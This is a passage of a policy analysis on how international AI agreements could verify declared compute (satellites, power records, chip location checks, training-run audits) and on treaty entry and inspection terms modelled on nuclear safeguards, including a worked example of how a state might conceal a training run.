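None of this finds chips that were never on the list. A random sample from an incomplete declaration can match perfectly.

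### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can search for undeclared data centres without the state's permission. They are useful for finding data centres that use about 10 megawatts or more, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need. A data centre of that size has cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

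At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An inspector could reasonably look into every unexplained user above a threshold of 10 megawatts, but a threshold of 100 kilowatts would leave millions of ordinary customers to rule out.

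These methods exist today, but the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips by putting a data centre underground or inside a factory, though the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the published research suggests.

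### Asking a chip where it is

An AI chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip answers using a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the location.

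Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry this size. A study by CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, compared five types of location check, according to Tavenner's interview with one of its researchers. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all the study's criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did.

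Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it to answer location checks from elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

A more basic problem is that these systems are meant to catch smugglers, and a government could hide chips from them by keeping the chips off the internet. A chip's failure to respond would raise suspicion only if inspectors already knew that the chip existed and should be responding.

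The US Congress may soon require location checks for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That month, the chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements. The bill may be added to the annual defence package, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of measures to restrict chip sales to China on 3 December.

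Even if the bill passes, it may not produce timed replies, because the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill also covers only exported chips, whereas an international declaration would have to include those in American data centres.

### What were the chips doing?

A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

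Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check training runs. Software on the chips would save snapshots of a model's weights during training. Inspectors would take the records from a sample of chips and test them on computers that both sides trusted. For instance, inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might still forge a convincing record, so inspectors would need further tests.

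Inspectors could use three technical methods to look for undeclared work at a known site. Security features inside the chips could record what they run. Separate devices could read the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure power use, and if a data centre used much more electricity than its declared work required, the operator would have to explain the difference.

All three are still at the research stage for this purpose. Today's chips have some of the necessary security features, but researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, and says states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres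 within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Simpler software can already tell AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But this result comes from settings where operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

Until new hardware is ready, people may be the best source of evidence. Inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a government could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people such a project needs.

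### Hiding 29,000 chips

Suppose that an agreement requires states to report every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, and that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

A state with a million chips could therefore carry out a secret run by hiding about 3 per cent of them, or 1 per cent (10,000 chips) if it were willing to wait 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for worldwide. If those chips were equally fast, they would be enough for more than 30 of the shorter runs at once.

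A building with 29,000 H100s would draw about 29 megawatts, so satellites would probably spot it unless the state took trouble to hide it. The state could instead spread the chips over 29 sites of 1,000 each, which would look ordinary from above. Training is harder when the chips are far apart, because they have to exchange a lot of data. Still, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the methods are improving quickly.

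The nearest nuclear equivalent to the 29,000 chips is a significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, this is 0.1 per cent of the throughput, and a loss that small can fall within measurement error. A loss of three per cent from a stock of chips should be easier to notice because chips can be counted, provided they had been recorded. Inspectors would have about as long to act in both cases. They would need to find the chips within 100 days to stop the run before it finished, and the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months.

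But the 8 kilograms is roughly what a bomb requires, while the 29,000 chips follow from a limit that negotiators chose. The number of chips also depends on how fast they are and how long the developer is willing to wait.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is now, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount they need halves every year, then in three years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵. About 3,600 chips could do that in 100 days, using less than 4 megawatts. The run would be below the reporting threshold, so the state would not have to hide it.

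Faster chips would reduce the number further. A developer can also stay under the limit by adding training to an existing model, using a larger model to teach a smaller one, or giving the finished model more computation each time someone uses it.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a limit that once covered only the largest developers soon covers many others. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations for this reason. The threshold therefore needs to rise over time if the rule is meant for the biggest models, but fall if it is meant for a particular dangerous ability. Negotiators would have to choose between these aims, and they have little agreement to start from. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a set amount of computation,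 with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

Lowering the threshold keeps the rule relevant but makes it harder to enforce, because a forbidden training run then fits in a smaller building. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same ability.

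### Where chips are unlike uranium

A state needs an enrichment plant to turn the low-enriched uranium in reactor fuel into weapons material. But most chips that run AI models for customers can also train new ones, and the operator only has to change the software. An inspector therefore learns less from accounting for every chip than from accounting for every fuel rod.

Unlike plutonium, chips can also be used from abroad. A company in one country can rent chips in a second country from an owner in a third, so each of the three governments could assume that another would declare the work. To close this gap, the state hosting the chips and the customer's home state would both have to report large rentals, but a host outside the agreement could still offer its chips to anyone.

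Commercial secrets are a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI data centres than to inspecting most nuclear plants. An inspector can measure plutonium without taking any away, but one who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests testing models, without revealing them, on computers in a data centre that both sides have verified. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors would supply and secure the machines, while the inspected side would control what information left the building. The result might be only "pass" or "fail". This could work, but states would need to build and test such a centre before they trusted it with their most valuable models.

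The basic method of nuclear accounting also doesn't work for model weights. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because there is less of it left in the store, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place. Counting chips can help inspectors notice when a state trains a large model or runs one for millions of users, but they can't use it to find out whether a second copy exists or who has it.

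## Inspection terms for joining an AI body, tested against the nuclear record

An AI body could make inspections a condition of joining in two ways. In the strict version, a state becomes a member only after it has filed its compute declaration and inspectors have begun monitoring the chips listed in it. In the milder version, the state can join at once but receives the benefits of membership, such as imported chips or access to advanced models, only once monitoring begins. The milder version requires a state to obey any limits on training from the day it joins, while under the strict version a state still waiting for monitoring to begin has no obligations to the body.

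The argument for either version has four premises: delay is dangerous, members have the most leverage over a state before they admit it, a standard text and inspectors can be ready on the first day, and the states that matter will still join.

### What the drafts ask for

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require members to accept inspections after they join. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Each member would also have to give the coalition's technical body a register of these chips, with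 their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Members would accept continuous monitoring at the declared sites.

None of the draft's fifteen articles explains how a state joins later. A state that joined in the third year would already have missed the 120-day deadline. The NPT's drafters avoided this problem with a separate rule for latecomers. The draft's appendix also sets a looser timetable than the treaty text. Monitoring starts on day 1 with clusters of more than 10,000 chips, then extends to those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The deadline for the smallest clusters is the second year.

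Other proposals are vaguer about timing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that participating countries monitor one another's compliance and that "in time" they could admit an agency's auditors to their data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would rely on checks built into the chips, with audits when someone contests a state's compliance. Baker and colleagues put declarations first, then checks, then enforcement, which would suit either version of the entry condition.

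Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has come closest to the milder version. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports his proposal for a forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Access would be conditional, but following the rules is a much vaguer test than letting inspectors in.

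### Why 18 months is too long

Most delays in concluding nuclear safeguards agreements did no known harm, but North Korea separated plutonium before inspectors could see the plant. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the IAEA's discovery of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations as a success for monitoring. But inspectors could find them only once North Korea's overdue agreement was in force.

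The NPT's 18-month limit would be riskier for AI because training capacity can grow so quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, which compounds to 8 to 11 times over 18 months. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year, or about fivefold over 18 months. Multiplying the two suggests that a state that kept pace with the leading developers could end the period with 40 to 60 times its initial effective capacity. This extrapolates from past trends, and few states would keep pace.

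Even without any growth, a state could misuse the time by finishing five consecutive 100-day training runs in 18 months. Even the draft's 120 days would be enough for one. Scher and colleagues reduce this risk by making members report any run above 10²² operations before it starts, but a state that wanted to cheat would not report the run.

Inspectors who arrive late may also find less evidence than they did in North Korea, because a finished AI model can be stored on an undeclared disk.

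Delay is much less dangerous in a state with hardly any chips, so the premise supports early inspections for states that already have large data centres, and for others as soon as they order chips.

### Leverage, a text and inspectors

Countries joining the EU agreed to close nuclear reactors, which supports the claim that applicants concede most before they enter. But West Germany and its Euratom partners won concessions from the NPT's sponsors by delaying ratification. A state with leading AI developers would be more like West Germany, because the other members would need it at least as much as it needed them.

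Members that export AI chips may also keep more leverage after a state joins than nuclear suppliers do. A reactor can run for decades, but Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a state that imports them has to keep importing replacements. This suggests that exporters could enforce a duty after entry better than the NPT's members could, which weakens the case for settling everything beforehand.

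The NPT began without a model safeguards agreement, but it could use an existing inspectorate. An AI body would start with neither. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring methods to annexes that negotiators would still have to write.

On the first day, inspectors could count chips, install cameras and measure electricity use, but they could not reliably tell what every chip was doing. The draft would require the owner to switch the chips off if the technical body decided that its methods could not give enough assurance. Few governments would accept that risk for their whole AI industry before anyone had tested the methods.

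Negotiators could avoid some of this by preparing the text and the inspectors before the treaty opens. Under the draft's staged plan, the United States and China would test ways of checking chip use in the third stage, before the full agreement takes effect in the fourth.

### Would the states that matter join?

This is the weakest premise. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported tentative American outreach to China that week, including a possible hotline. A hotline would be useful, but it is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

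India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT even though it let states join before inspections were in place. An AI body that required inspections before membership would also have a competitor. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founders include Russia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aims as cooperation and global governance, and does not mention inspections. A government that disliked the first body's inspectors could join the Shanghai organization instead and still say it supported international rules.

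AI companies disagree about whether China should be a member. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that an OpenAI vice president suggested an organisation like the IAEA in which China could take part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told leaders at the G7 summit in June that cooperation on chip trade and access to advanced models should exclude China (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)). If the body excluded China regardless of what inspections China accepted, its entry terms would give China no reason to accept any.

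Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. That is plausible, since the two could offer chips and threaten sanctions. But the entry terms can't create the political will needed for those two to join, which Scher and colleagues accept does not yet exist.

### A deadline with an automatic consequence

Unlike the NPT, an AI treaty could attach an automatic consequence to its deadline for filing a register. Exporters would have to stop sending chips to any member that missed it, without anyone having to prove bad faith or win a vote. Ansari points out that an "IAEA for AI" would depend on states' consent and have no enforcement power of its own. But exporters can withhold a shipment without entering the buyer's territory.

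Negotiators would also have to decide what happens when the inspectors are late. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier version of the same draft treaty, treated a training run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. The later version requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before a run can start. This is safer, but it lets either government delay another country's AI work by doing nothing.

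An automatic penalty could fall hardest on small governments that are disorganised rather than dishonest, as Timor-Leste's probably was. The treaty could reduce this harm by resuming shipments on the day the register arrives. It could also pause the deadline if the body itself causes the delay, as the IAEA did by sending North Korea the wrong text. There is no equally good solution for a state that makes its own chips, because an export ban would hardly affect it.

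### Inspection rules in an annex, and a way to change them

An AI treaty could include its model inspection agreement as an annex, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its inspection rules, so that no state could join and then spend decades negotiating inspections separately.

But negotiators spent 12 years on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and AI could change completely in that time. A mistake in a common text also affects every member that adopts it, as happened with the IAEA's small quantities protocol. A short annex would be quicker to write and easier to get right. It could set out who may enter a data centre, how much notice they must give and what a state must declare, and leave training thresholds and measuring equipment to technical rules.

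The body would then need the power to tighten those technical rules without asking every parliament to ratify them. Otherwise it could end up like the IAEA, with 46 NPT parties that still have no Additional Protocol in force. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change training limits at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council, at first just the United States and China, could also amend the treaty without the other members' consent.

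Other countries would be right to object to that last power, because their parliaments would be accepting in advance whatever two foreign governments agreed on. These countries could leave with 12 months' notice, but the draft would make them hand over or disable their large chip clusters first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 90 days for objections, is a better model for technical changes. A large training run could nearly finish in that time, so an AI treaty could combine the objection period with temporary emergency changes. This combination is an inference from the two texts and appears in neither.

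### Lighter terms that end when a state buys more chips

A state with a few dozen chips doesn't need the same inspections as the United States. The body could let such a state file a short declaration once a year and skip routine visits, much as the small quantities protocol does for states with little nuclear material. These terms would end automatically when the state's chip total passed a set limit.

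Saudi Arabia kept its exemption while building a reactor, and the IAEA depended on small states to report their own growth. An AI body could reduce both problems by ending a state's lighter terms when it orders the chips and having exporters report the order. Inspectors should also have the right to visit from the start, as they do under the IAEA's revised text.

This would not catch smuggled chips, and the limit would become too high as developers learned to do more with less computation. The lighter terms could therefore expire every two years unless the state accepted the current limit.

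### Whose inspectors?

Euratom and ABACC show that regional inspectors can do much of the inspection work if a central body can check it. A regional AI inspectorate could count chips and maintain cameras, while the central body took its own samples. This might reassure companies that would rather not have inspectors from a rival power in their data centres.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would do the opposite. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every permitted training run above 10²² operations in any member country, and both governments would receive all the information the technical body collected. Between the two powers, this resembles how Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. Companies in Japan or France might see this arrangement as giving two competitors a look at their code, even though the draft forbids inspectors to take data away.

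Under regional inspection, neighbours may prefer to overlook each other's cheating. Regional inspectors would also rely on national regulators for records, and those regulators vary in quality. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes uneven enforcement by China's technology regulators but calls the country's civil nuclear regulation a success by most accounts, with IAEA inspectors working alongside Chinese agencies.

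The central right to verify solves both problems, provided the inspected state can't block it. The draft would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, a power no member of the IAEA's Board has.

### Chips only for states that accept inspections

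Scher and colleagues propose that exporters normally approve chip sales to members and refuse them to everyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines, even to members, would need the Executive Council's consensus, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

Some exporters and buyers have begun to cooperate on a much smaller scale. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent unauthorised transfers and misuse of AI technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists Japan, South Korea, the UAE and Qatar among the signatories, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML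 are based. The group would need to grow before it could control supply.

Taiwan might not be able to join an AI treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The nuclear record suggests that suppliers will eventually make an exception for a customer they want to please, as they did for India in 2008. With so few chip suppliers, a rule would be easier to agree on, but one government's exception could ruin it. It would help if exporters only had to check whether the buyer had filed its register and admitted inspectors, not judge its intentions. A government could still waive the test, but the waiver would be harder to disguise.

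States outside the agreement could also rent chips instead of buying them. The draft allows this if the chips are in a member country and monitored. Renting would keep the training visible but give those states less reason to join.

### Three applicants, one calendar

The three states below and their numbers are invented. The calendar adapts the dates in Scher and colleagues' draft to the milder version. Each state must obey the training limits from day 0. It gets the benefits of membership once it has declared its chips and inspectors have begun monitoring them. If its register is not complete by day 120, exporters stop all chip shipments to it.

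| Date | Frontier state: 2 million chips at 60 large sites, and several leading developers | Host state: 150,000 chips at five sites, almost all foreign-owned | Small state: 12 chips at a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Lists its 60 large sites | Lists the five sites and their owners | Files a short declaration and accepts the inspectors' right to visit |
| Days 1–100 | Inspectors start at the largest sites, then move to smaller ones | Owners let inspectors in, if national law requires it | Inspectors visit once, and benefits start |
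| Day 120 | Full register due | Full register due | Nothing further due |
| Month 14 | Regular updates | Regular updates | A company orders 5,000 chips, and the lighter terms end |

The frontier state can easily list its large sites, since satellites have probably found them already, but monitoring them is harder. Scher and colleagues note that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, the 60 sites would need 120 inspectors. Under the strict version, the state would remain outside the treaty, free to train whatever it liked, until the body had hired them.

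Even under the milder version, the state could hide 29,000 chips, about 1.5 per cent of its stock, and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations before the register was due. It also needs few imported chips, so withholding benefits would put little pressure on it. Its main reason to accept inspectors would probably be to get them into a rival's data centres. It might therefore insist that both states file their declarations on the same day.

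The host state depends on imports, so the export rule gives the body leverage over it. But the state may know little about what its foreign customers do with their chips, and it needs a law that makes the owners admit inspectors. If its parliament were as slow to pass that law as Congress was to allow inspections of American chemical plants, shipments would stop on day 120. The cloud companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for the law.

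The owners could also move chips abroad before the host joined. Once it had joined, the draft would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for any transfer. The first declaration should therefore include chips that left during the previous year, which the draft does not require.

The small state's 12 chips would take more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one visit is enough. The 5,000 chips the company orders in month 14 could reach that total in just over two days. The exporter reports the order to the body, and the state has to accept full monitoring before the chips leave the factory. The NPT's timetable would have given the state another four months to bring an inspection agreement into force.
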